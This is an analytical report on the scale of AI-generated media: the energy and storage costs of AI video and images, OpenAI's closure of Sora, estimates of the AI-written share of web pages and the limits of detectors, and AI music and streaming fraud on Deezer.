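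If people kept making the same number of clips at the same quality, the assumed technical progress would cut electricity use by 39% by 2030. Under the reference scenario, software would have to reduce the computing work per clip by about 75% every year to keep greenhouse-gas emissions at their 2026 level. With the fastest improvement that Coignion and colleagues tested, 30% a year, emissions in 2030 would still be 27.5 times their 2026 level.

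Their mass-adoption scenario multiplies the number of videos by 60, to 430 billion in 2030. This would require 14.9 million GPUs, a peak of 37.5 gigawatts and 250 TWh a year, nearly six times the electricity that all of Google's data centres used in 2025. At $40,000 each, the price Zheng and colleagues give for Nvidia's B200 chip, the GPUs would cost about $600 billion. Manufacturers would also struggle to build them, since the four largest designers of AI chips already took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. The videos would total about nine minutes a year for each person on Earth, roughly as much footage as YouTube receives now.

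Coignion and colleagues present their mass adoption scenario as a test of their model rather than a forecast. They call the reference scenario a lower bound on demand, partly because Google's token count has grown much faster. That comparison is weak, because giving a chatbot a longer document to read raises Google's count without creating any video.

### The weakest inputs

The number of videos depends heavily on one company's post, but the energy per clip may be even less certain. Coignion and colleagues estimated the average of 24.4 watt-hours by taking measurements of Wan 2.1, a small open model, and scaling them to match another team's estimate for one clip from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5. Matching Google's Veo 3 instead would have given an average of about 7 watt-hours, and matching HunyuanVideo-1.5, an open model, would have given about 114. The right value depends mostly on Grok Imagine,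 which the other team's survey doesn't cover.

The total could also be higher because the model includes only one clip per Grok Imagine prompt, although Grok Imagine renders about four. Coignion and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since they leave out sound, video editing and delivery to viewers. This is doubtful for electricity, because the 2026 figure could be too high, even with these omissions, if most services run as efficiently as Veo 3.

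The clip lengths and resolutions all come from Sora's feed, where 76% of clips lasted five seconds and 80% were in 480p. Because computation grows with the square of the number of blocks, even a moderate shift towards longer clips on other services would raise energy use considerably. Training energy is even harder to estimate. The researchers extrapolated from a few published runs of small open models and assumed 20 to 40 runs a year across the industry.

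The 2030 figures have the least support, as the paper acknowledges. They apply the formula to longer and higher-resolution clips than the measurements covered, which probably overstates the energy per clip. But energy per clip does rise with length and resolution, so a forecast of AI video needs assumptions about both, as well as about the number of clips.

### Image limits in 2025 and the end of Sora

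In 2025 OpenAI introduced native image generation in ChatGPT, in which the chat model makes the pictures itself. More than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week. Zheng and colleagues recount that OpenAI reported its GPUs were "melting" and imposed emergency limits. They say that FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, takes about eight seconds to make one image on one GPU. At that speed, 100 million images a day would keep about 9,300 GPUs busy around the clock, and the busiest hours would need more. OpenAI's own model may be faster or slower.

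OpenAI was short of chips it could assign to images at a few days' notice. Electricity was probably not the problem. Coignion and colleagues cite measurements that imply about 3 watt-hours per image, so 100 million images a day would draw an average of only about 12 megawatts.

The Sora app faced the same shortage. OpenAI launched it in September 2025, and by the end of the year free users could make only six videos a day. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* quotes the head of Sora, Bill Peebles, explaining that "our GPUs are melting", and notes similar restrictions on Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro.

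On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the API's shutdown date. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), the company also said it would not offer video generation in ChatGPT.

By then Sora was losing its audience. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that it had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but that downloads had fallen 45% by January. The number of users fell from about a million to 500,000 while the app cost about $1 million a day, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*.

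OpenAI said it was shutting down Sora because it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the company needed to focus its computing capacity on automated researchers and companies. "It's always about compute," he added, as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*.

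Journalists emphasized different reasons for Sora's shutdown. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* pointed to the app's waning popularity. The Decoder added copyright disputes, fears for OpenAI's brand and, above all, competition from Anthropic in coding and business products. Futurism's *Slopped Out* cites the same Wall Street Journal report as evidence that OpenAI wanted the chips for its next models, and that neither the bills nor the legal risk was the deciding factor.

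OpenAI's finances support Futurism's reading. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, about 0.3% of the $110 billion in new investment the company had recently announced. By closing Sora, OpenAI also lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. If its main problem had been a lack of cash, it would have had good reason to keep that deal. OpenAI still had to choose which product would give up its chips, and Sora was an easy choice because it had lost half its users.

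Sora's daily cost works out to about $16 per public video, based on the roughly 61,000 a day that Coignion and colleagues counted. But they estimate that the chip time for an eight-second 720p clip costs between $0.30 and $1.20. Private videos, idle chips and development costs may explain the gap, and the daily cost and video count may also refer to different months.

Closing Sora did little to reduce the world's output of AI video, because its public clips made up less than 0.4% of the 6.2 billion. But the closure shows that a company can end a service within weeks when it has a better use for the chips. Coignion and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out such decisions.

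### Keeping the file, a compact form or only the prompt

OpenAI says it will permanently delete Sora users' data once they have had time to export it. The price of disks can't be the reason, because the 3.3 million public videos in the crawl average about 2.5 megabytes each. Together they take up about 8 terabytes, less than a third of one large hard drive.

Zheng and colleagues put a terabyte of hard disk at $20 in 2025 and assume that the price falls by 10% a year. Drives last about five years, so anyone who wants to keep data has to buy new ones repeatedly. For a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), the first set costs $20,000, the second about $11,800 and the third about $7,000. Each set costs 59% as much as the one before, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59, and the whole endless series adds up to

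$20,000 ÷ (1 − 0.59) ≈ $48,800.

Electricity costs $315 in the first year and falls at the same rate, which adds about $3,200 to the total. On these assumptions, an operator could store a petabyte forever for about $52,000.

By 2026 people were requesting AI images about 80 million times a day. If each request produced one 3-megabyte image, the images would take up about 240 terabytes a day, or 88 petabytes a year. Disks for one copy of a year's images would cost about $1.75 million, and power for the first year would add about $28,000. Disks for three copies would cost $5.3 million. Some requests produce several images and some files are larger, but storing even ten times as much data would cost little compared with what the large AI companies spend on chips.

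Zheng and colleagues also model the amount of new data growing by 20% a year. Spending on disks for new data would then rise by only 8% a year, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If the amount of new data doubled every year, spending would rise by 80% a year, and storage would eventually become expensive.

Both results depend on disk prices continuing to fall. Zheng and colleagues mention that the 2011 floods in Thailand raised hard-drive prices by damaging the supply chain, and that demand from AI is now raising the price of memory and solid-state drives. If hard-disk prices stopped falling, storing a petabyte would cost another $20,000 every five years, and the total would grow without limit.

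An operator could instead delete the image, keep the prompt and regenerate the image when someone asks. At the 2025 prices that Zheng and colleagues use, generating an image costs about 0.1 cents. Disk space for 3 megabytes costs about 0.006 cents, or about 0.016 cents if the operator keeps the file forever. Regenerating the image once therefore costs more than six times as much as storing it permanently.

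Many image models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and turn it into pixels only at the end. Zheng and colleagues propose storing every latent, along with finished copies of the images that people request most. For FLUX.1-dev, the latent takes up a sixth of the space of the finished image. Turning it into pixels takes 40 milliseconds, while generating the image again takes eight seconds and 200 times as much computation.

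They calculated what each approach would have cost on the platform whose requests they had recorded, which held 92.3 million images. In the two rows that include popular images, the operator keeps finished copies of a tenth of them, enough to answer 87% of requests.

| What the operator keeps | Cost over almost three years |
|---|---|
| Latents and popular images | $2,900 |
| Every image, on hard disk | $5,800 |
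| Every image, on tape | $23,800 |
| Prompts and popular images | $270,000 |
| Prompts only | $2.11 million |

Tape is cheaper per terabyte than disk, but this collection is too small to justify the drives and the robotic library. Storing latents halves the bill, saving $2,900 over almost three years. No platform of this size would redesign its systems for that, though the saving could matter to a company with thousands of times as many images.

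Under the cost model's assumptions, keeping only the prompts doesn't become cheaper than keeping the finished images until the 2040s, even though computing gets 30% cheaper each year and disks only 10%. An operator can also recreate an image from its prompt only while they can still run the model that made it, and even then different chips or software can change the image slightly.

### Network load follows views

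The network traffic from a file is its size multiplied by the number of times someone fetches it. One clip with a million views moves as much data as a million clips of the same size that are each watched once, by their makers. An image that nobody opens uses disk space but no network capacity.

In Zheng and colleagues' record, which runs to March 2026, the platform held about 277 terabytes of images and answered 2.07 billion requests for them. At 3 megabytes per request, it sent about 6.2 petabytes, 22 times as much as it stored. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.55 gigabits per second, roughly half the capacity of a one-gigabit home connection. Requests come in bursts, so the platform needs more capacity than that, but its images are a small load by internet standards.

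Video needs more bandwidth, though still not much while few people watch each clip. If each of the 7.16 billion clips in Coignion and colleagues' central estimate were sent once, to the person who ordered it, the services would send about 18 petabytes in a year, an average of 4.6 gigabits per second worldwide. The longer and sharper clips of the mass-adoption scenario would need about 950 gigabits per second, and a hundred times as much if each had a hundred viewers.

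Large audiences for AI video would not necessarily add much traffic, because people have a limited number of hours to watch. Someone who watches an hour of AI clips instead of an hour of filmed ones at the same quality puts about the same load on the network. Traffic rises if people watch for longer or at higher resolution. It could also rise if more programs, such as the crawlers that collect training data, download files, because human viewing time doesn't limit how much they download.

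### More bits than atoms

The physicist Melvin Vopson extrapolated the growth of all digital data in *The information catastrophe* (2020). He started from an estimate that the world produces 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes a day, or about 7.3 × 10²¹ bits a year. The 88 petabytes of AI images in the example above would be about 0.01% of the yearly total. Vopson assumed growth of 20% a year and asked when the number of bits would exceed the number of atoms on Earth, about 10⁵⁰.

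The answer is the value of *n*, in years, for which

7.3 × 10²¹ × 1.2ⁿ = 10⁵⁰.

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(10⁵⁰ ÷ (7.3 × 10²¹)) ÷ ln 1.2, or about 355 years, which Vopson rounds to about 350. He estimates that well before then, producing the bits would require more power than humanity now uses. He also calculates that digital information would make up half of Earth's mass after about 500 years, but this depends on his conjecture that a stored bit has mass, which no experiment has confirmed.

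The date when the bits would outnumber the atoms depends far more on the growth rate than on the starting estimate. If the world already produced a thousand times as much data, that date would come only 38 years sooner. With growth of 50% a year it would come after about 160 years, and with 10% after about 680.

The arithmetic is correct, and it proves that data production can't grow by 20% a year for 350 years. But any quantity that grows at a constant percentage eventually exceeds any fixed limit, so the same calculation applies to bacteria or bank deposits. It doesn't show what will stop the growth or when. Vopson counts the bits that people produce in a year, including many that they delete, so his result is not a forecast of how much data will exist.

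Cost would limit data storage long before the supply of atoms did. At $20 per terabyte, disks for all the data in Vopson's first year would cost about $18 billion. If data grew by 20% a year and prices fell by 10%, the annual cost would rise by 8% a year and exceed the size of today's world economy, roughly $110 trillion, after about 113 years. Well before then, people would have started to delete more data or produce less of it.

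AI video would reach a limit even sooner if its electricity use kept growing as in Coignion and colleagues' reference scenario, where it rises 74-fold in four years, almost tripling every year. At that rate, it would grow from 53.6 TWh in 2030 to more than the world's current electricity generation, about 30,000 TWh a year, in 2036.

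## AI-written articles on the web

An article takes up a few kilobytes and costs almost nothing to generate, so storage and electricity won't stop AI text from filling the web. Researchers can now check the 90% forecast mentioned earlier against measurements.

### Where the 90% forecast came from

The 90% figure became famous through *Facing reality?* (2022), a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, on deepfakes (fake video, images and sound made with AI). In a background chapter, Europol wrote that experts thought as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". It gave no data or method, and it didn't say whether the 90% referred to items, bytes or views.

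Europol's footnote for the number cites a single source, the 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* by the writer and consultant Nina Schick. The number didn't come from the more than 80 law-enforcement experts Europol had gathered to discuss future trends. The date is also uncertain, because Riva Media's speaker biography, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives the book's prediction as over 90% by 2030.

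Schick advises Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*. Synthesia's chief executive, Riparbelli, made a similar prediction in the year her book came out. *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (Riparbelli, 2025) recalls his forecast that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025, and admits that the actual share is hard to measure. There is no evidence that either took the number from the other. Both were guessing about a technology that hardly anyone used yet, and Riparbelli had a product to sell.

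The headline of Harrison's Futurism article, *Experts*, made Europol's forecast sound more certain by changing "may be" to "will be". Klein (2024) writes in *Sourcing Truth* that his newsletter then copied the figure from Futurism. He had thought it exaggerated, but he considered Europol a respectable source.

### Three studies with different denominators

To test the forecast, researchers need a sample of the web and a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Most take the sample from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of public web pages into an open archive.

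Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers only new articles. The marketing firm randomly sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, all at least 100 words long and published between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran each through three commercial AI detectors and averaged the results. AI had written most of the text in 35.9% of the articles published a year after ChatGPT's November 2022 release. The share was 49.6% in early 2025, 50.9% in late 2025 and 49.9% in early 2026.

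About 39,700 of the articles appeared after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 3,000 per quarter. With samples of that size, chance can move a quarterly figure by almost two percentage points in either direction. The series therefore can't show whether AI or human articles are slightly ahead, but a rise of five points or more would have been visible.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Open Pangram, a free detector, to check 10,000 English web pages of every kind and age from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of all pages and 35% of those published since ChatGPT's release showed significant signs of AI authorship.

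The 35% has a weaker basis than the 10%. Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, says in its methods that only 10 to 15% of pages contain a publication date. The July figure therefore comes from at most 1,500 pages. These are not a random selection, because blog posts and news stories usually have dates, while shop pages and contact forms often don't.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a different archive, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. They sampled English-language websites every month from August 2022 to May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. By May 2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published sites.

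| Study | What the share refers to | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, averaged | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |

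These figures can all be right. Suppose the web had 1,000 pages, 700 older than ChatGPT and 300 newer. The newer ones are 180 articles and 120 other pages, such as product listings. If AI wrote 90 of those articles and 15 of the other pages, it wrote 50% of new articles (90 of 180), 35% of new pages (105 of 300) and 10.5% of all pages (105 of 1,000).

Now suppose that people publish another 300 pages in the same proportions and delete nothing. AI has still written half of the new articles, but its share of the whole web has risen from 10.5% to 16% (210 of 1,300 pages). AI's share of new articles can therefore stay level while its share of all pages keeps rising, until the old pages are a negligible part of the web.

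### The share of all pages is still rising

In the largest study of all types of web pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues analyzed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

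Even this estimate is far below the forecast of 90%. But for English pages alone, the estimate is 32.8%, more than three times the share that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier with the same free detector and archive.

Part of the gap comes from correcting for detector error. A detector misses some AI pages and flags some human ones, so the share it flags is

flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*,

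where *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true share gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram detects about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts from outside its training data. Bestvater and colleagues found that it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At these rates, if it flags 10% of pages, the estimated share that is AI-generated is (10 − 1) ÷ (72.5 − 1), or 12.6%.

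The two teams also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the archive. Bestvater and colleagues describe no such minimum. If all the AI text were on the longer pages, 12.6% of all pages would make up about 22% of the longer ones.

That still leaves a gap of 11 points. The teams used different cut-offs for calling a page AI-written, and Bestvater and colleagues' text files may have included menus and footers that made AI pages look more human. Visokay and colleagues, who produced the higher estimate, meant to use two independent detectors for English pages, but found that the second, Binoculars, did little better than chance on real web pages. Their estimate therefore depends heavily on how many AI pages they assume the other detector, Open Pangram, misses.

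The growth in the AI-written share of web pages is more certain than its exact size. In Bestvater and colleagues' uncorrected figures, the AI share of pages on .com addresses rose from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in 2026, so growth accelerated there too.

That acceleration is hard to reconcile with a plateau across all new pages. If the share of AI text among new pages stays constant, the yearly rise in its share of all pages is roughly

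rise = turnover × (AI share of new pages − AI share of all pages),

where turnover is the fraction of the web that new pages replace each year. As AI's share of all pages approaches its share of new ones, the rise should slow. But for pages in English only, it went from 6.7 points a year before 2025 to 10.8 points a year afterwards. If half of new pages were AI-written in the later period, as Graphite found for articles, turnover would have been about 42% a year. The same calculation for the earlier period, with Graphite's lower shares, gives about 25%.

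The most likely explanation seems to be that AI's share kept rising among new pages that are not articles, because Graphite's sample excludes product descriptions, company home pages and service listings. Alternatively, the web may have begun to replace its pages much faster, or site owners may have used AI to rewrite old pages. No published data settles which explanation is right. A change in which pages Common Crawl visits could also have contributed.

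### Whether detectors are hiding more growth

A detector that can't recognize text from the newest models would produce a false plateau, with the share it flags staying flat while AI text keeps spreading. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) probably shows this happening. He and Govindan looked for websites where AI had written most of the informational text. They scored 15 pages on each of 117,069 sites and judged each site as a whole, so an error on one page matters less. Among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. The share rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and then fell.

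He and Govindan suspect that the fall came from their detector rather than the web. They used Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. In September 2026 they tested it on 67 sites made with a new version of the website builder Wix, and it flagged none of them. It also missed every test site they made with five of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By this measure, text from these models had become as unpredictable as human text.

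Graphite's plateau is less likely to be an error of this kind. Pangram's commercial detector, one of the three that Graphite used, identified all 67 new Wix sites. Graphite also tested its detectors on 2,000 articles from each of three models available by early 2026. In the worst result, Copyleaks missed 4.9% of the articles from Gemini 3.1 Pro. To hide a rise in the AI share of new articles from 50% to 60%, the detectors would have had to miss about one AI article in six.

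The test articles were easy cases, though, because each came straight from a model that was given a short summary and told to write an article. Graphite did not test drafts that a person had heavily edited, so a shift towards such drafts could still hide some growth.

Better detection is expensive. Checking 1,320 pages with Pangram's commercial service cost He and Govindan about $100, or almost 8 cents a page. At that price, checking the 1.59 billion pages with enough text in an average crawl would cost about $120 million. Researchers who want to track the whole web will have to keep relying on small samples or on free detectors that miss text from the newest models.

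### How many AI pages there are

Graphite's percentages don't show whether the number of AI articles is growing. With AI writing half of all articles in both 2025 and 2026, the number of AI articles would have doubled if the total had doubled, and fallen if human writers had published fewer.

If an estimated 24% of pages contain AI text, an average crawl has about 380 million such pages. The crawls in Visokay and colleagues' study contained between 1.11 and 2.06 billion pages with enough text, so the number ranges from about 270 to 490 million per crawl. Each count covers only the pages that one crawler fetched in about two weeks, so it doesn't measure the total for the web or the rate of production.

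Common Crawl can't reach pages that require a login, sites that block its crawler, or content inside apps. Axios notes that some paywalled sites block the crawler. People presumably write most of the text on those sites, so leaving them out would make AI's share look too high. The archive also omits much of social media, and detectors are unreliable on very short posts, so it is unclear whether AI's share is higher or lower there.

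The best evidence on volume comes from individual sites. He and Govindan counted the new pages an archive captured on 446 mostly machine-written sites that were already active before ChatGPT's release. The median site had 2.3 times as many new pages after the release as before. For 1,389 other sites, the median ratio was 0.7. The sites came from Bing search results, so they may not represent the web, but the comparison suggests that AI text replaces some human writing and also adds to the total.

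A few owners publish very large numbers of articles. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared an account for advertising income and had more than 290,000 posts between them, on subjects such as recipes and home decoration. Each site credits all its articles to a single invented author. On another site, every car-maintenance guide began with a stray formatting code, almost certainly left by a language model, that anyone checking the page would have removed.

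Owners set up these sites, often to make money. In Common Crawl, He and Govindan found a clear financial motive on 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites, compared with 59.9% of the others. Nothing in these studies suggests that one article triggers the next without an owner's involvement. No rule requires owners to check articles before publishing them, so review capacity doesn't limit their output.

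### Why the share of new articles stopped rising

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* described the plateau as an apparent limit on machine-written text. Graphite attributes the plateau to publishers discovering that AI articles do poorly in search. Its evidence is the search study mentioned earlier, which found that AI had written 14% of the articles that rank in Google Search. The AI articles that did appear tended to rank lower than human ones. Graphite also found that AI had written 18% of the articles cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity.

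AI wrote 14% of ranked articles and 50% of new ones, but this gap may not mean that search engines penalize AI-written articles, because an article that ranks today may have appeared years before ChatGPT. In the imaginary web of 1,000 pages, suppose that 420 of the 700 older pages are articles, the same proportion as among the newer ones. The web then has 600 articles, of which AI wrote 90, or 15%. A search engine that ignored authorship would show about that share, so the 14% figure is evidence of a penalty only if the ranked articles are as recent as the new ones.

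The lower ranking of AI articles is better evidence, but they may rank low because they appear on sites with few links, where a human article would rank low too. Search engines have long used links between sites to judge a site's importance. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of sites and 11.6% of pages in the most-linked group.

Bing's search results don't fit Graphite's explanation well. Researchers He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing between February and August 2025, when the share of AI articles had already stopped rising. At least one site with mostly machine-written content appeared in the top 20 results for 63.5% of the searches, and such sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. Google may treat these sites more harshly than Bing does. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study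 finds* reports that Google openly gives AI content lower priority, but a Google spokesperson told Axios that not all content made with AI counts as spam.

Evidence that AI articles get less search traffic would not be enough to show that publishers cut back for that reason. Graphite calls this explanation a hypothesis, and it did not measure traffic or ask publishers about their decisions. It also has a commercial interest in the idea that mass-produced articles fail, because it helps companies attract visitors from search.

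The idea is plausible because of how these sites earn money. He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites carry fewer subscription and donation links than others (3.1% against 8.6%) and seem to depend on one-off visits. If search engines stopped sending visitors to a site without regular readers, publishing more articles would bring in little extra money.

TechRadar suggests another explanation, without data, that publishers are moving from full automation to combining AI with human work. In Graphite's analysis, GPTZero classed 6.4% of articles as mixed, and Pangram classed 1.9% as containing AI-assisted text. These low figures are only weak evidence against the explanation, because Graphite had not tested the detectors on heavily edited drafts.

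It is also possible that most publishers who want AI articles already use AI, while the rest have reasons to avoid it. He and Govindan found that personal and organizational sites are rarely mostly machine-written, and they suggest that the owners have little to gain or don't want to risk their reputations. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on about 6% of pages on American government and university sites (.gov and .edu) and 29.5% of .com pages. These differences fit the explanation, but they don't show that adoption by commercial publishers has stopped.

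Search ranking is the only one of these explanations that has been measured directly, and the measurements conflict. This explanation also can't apply to every site. For example, He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical sites full of machine-written articles, with no advertisements and nothing for sale. They linked to other sites, whose owners pay a Russian network called SAPE for such links in order to rank higher in search results. The articles are there for search engines to index, so the sites can serve their purpose without human readers.

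## AI-generated music on Deezer

Streaming services record how many songs they receive and how often each one is played, so we can directly compare the supply of music with its audience. The French service Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures. Its count of AI music includes only tracks made entirely with a generator such as Suno or Udio. It excludes songs made only partly with AI, which may be common. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* cites a Rolling Stone investigation that found top producers and songwriters quietly using AI generators.

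### Ninefold growth in deliveries

The first two figures in the series come from Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer* and *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer*, and the January 2026 figure comes from its *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026). The rest come from Deezer's announcements, including *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

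| Month | AI tracks per day | Share of deliveries | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 29% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 9% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 29% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 7% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 9% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 10% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 0% |

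The daily count of tracks grew by about 16% a month in the first year and by about 9% a month from January to June 2026. Although percentage growth slowed, the average monthly increase in the daily count rose from about 4,100 tracks to about 6,700. Growth rates for single intervals are less reliable because the intervals are short and Deezer rounds its figures.

It is unclear whether growth stopped in June, because Deezer's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), repeats the July wording almost exactly, and its figure may not be a new measurement. The announcement also says that Deezer excluded over 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer had tagged 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves 28.6 million for the next eight months, or about 118,000 a day. The daily figures for those months add up to only about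 19 million. Deezer doesn't explain the difference. The larger total may include older songs that the detector found in the catalogue later, or the daily figures may be too low.

Dividing the daily number of AI tracks by their share of deliveries gives the total number of tracks delivered. In November 2025, about 50,000 AI tracks a day made up 34% of deliveries, according to Deezer (2025), so the service was receiving about 147,000 tracks a day, of which 97,000 were not fully AI-generated. The number of other tracks has stayed between about 77,000 and 97,000 a day since the series began, so AI songs have added to the supply of other music rather than replacing it. If the other tracks stayed at 90,000 a day and AI tracks doubled from 90,000 to 180,000, the AI share would rise only from half to two thirds. A share near one half is therefore no sign that AI music has reached a ceiling, although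 AI's share of new web articles did level off near one half.

### Counts from Tidal and Apple

Deezer has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, so it benefits if the industry sees AI music as a large problem. Two competitors have published their own figures.

In November 2026, Tidal announced that 43% of the tracks it had received over 90 days were AI-generated and that it would start rejecting 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day (Engadget, *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*, 2026). Tidal reportedly uses a detector from another company, Ircam Amplify (T3, *Tidal deletes 29 million tracks as the music streaming backlash begins*, 2026), while Apple Music built its own. AppleInsider reports that more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple in April 2026 were fully AI-generated, compared with 44% at Deezer at the time.

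Deezer's percentages are a little higher, but three separate detectors gave results on roughly the same scale. Adding up the services' counts would count many songs more than once, because musicians and labels usually send songs through distributors, which deliver the same track to many services.

### How much people listen

Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3% of streams, or plays, on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, typically with bots. The genuine share of all streams is then

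(1% to 3%) × (1 − 0.85) = 0.15% to 0.45%,

or between one play in 670 and one in 220.

The estimate is rough. "Up to 85%" is a maximum, and a note in Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) still gives up to 70%, which would double the genuine share from 15% to 30%. The estimate also counts any bots that Deezer failed to detect as listeners. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the figure doesn't measure how much people would play them if the service treated all songs alike. But Apple's figure is similar, with AI music making up less than 0.5% of usage.

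A different measurement makes AI music look far more popular. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The two findings are compatible. If 0.2% of saved songs are AI-generated, a collection of 420 songs has about a 57% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.998⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.57).

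A few AI songs find large audiences. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) describes The Velvet Sundown, a wholly AI-generated band that gained over 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, and TechCentral.ie reports that a computer-generated track topped the iTunes charts in five countries in April 2026. But Deezer says most of the AI tracks it receives are never played by listeners or bots. On Tidal, 96% of AI tracks had no streams in three months, according to Media Drum World's *Tidal to delete 27m AI tracks* (2026). Neither service gives a comparable figure for human songs, so we can't tell how unusual this is.

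### Royalties without listeners

Most streaming services put subscription money into a shared pool and divide it according to plays:

payment = pool × own streams ÷ all streams.

Suppose the pool is $1 million and people play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. If someone uses bots to add 10 million plays, they collect about $47,600, and every genuine play earns almost 5% less. The service still pays out $1 million, and no single musician loses much.

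The person running the bots needs songs they own the rights to, and needs a lot of them, because millions of sudden plays of a single track would alert the service. A musician might take days or weeks to write a song, while a generator produces one almost instantly.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran such a scheme from 2017 to 2024. He bought hundreds of thousands of AI songs from a co-conspirator, according to the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that the supplier was the chief executive of an AI music company and at one point sent him thousands of songs a week. According to NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat*, Smith ran as many as 10,000 fake accounts at a time and paid for them with fraudulently obtained debit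 cards.

In October 2018 he wrote that "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. At one point his bots were playing more than 660,000 songs a day and earning over $1.2 million a year, or about half a cent per play, according to WFAE's *NC musician charged with streaming fraud aided by AI* (2024). Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, those plays would have come to only about three a day per song. He needed more songs because the services' fraud checks look for sudden spikes.

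If those earnings came from 10,000 accounts, each account brought in about $10 a month, so the scheme was profitable only if accounts cost less than that. Family plans, which cover several users for one price, would have lowered the cost per account. In April 2023, Smith's songs had 81 million streams on YouTube Music family plans, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue. In October 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $8.1 million.

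Smith ordered the songs because he expected to make money from them. His bots played songs but didn't commission new ones, so the output didn't trigger further output.

The case shows how royalties can drive volume, but not how much of today's volume they explain. Deezer says the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraud, but its evidence is about plays, not uploads. A track that is never played earns nothing. Some uploaders may hope for a hit or enjoy making songs, and others may use bots to play their tracks on other services.

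Streaming fraud doesn't depend on AI songs, since at least two thirds of the fraudulent streams on Deezer in 2025 were of other music. Deezer classed 8% of all its streams that year as fraudulent, and fraudulent plays of AI tracks made up at most 2.55% of all streams (85% of 3%).

### Rules on uploads, reach and reward

Deezer has introduced its rules on AI music one at a time since 2025.

| Measure | Date | What it restricts |
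|---|---|---|
| No place in recommendations or editorial playlists | January 2025 | Reach |
| Label on albums with AI tracks | June 2025 | Reach, if listeners avoid them |
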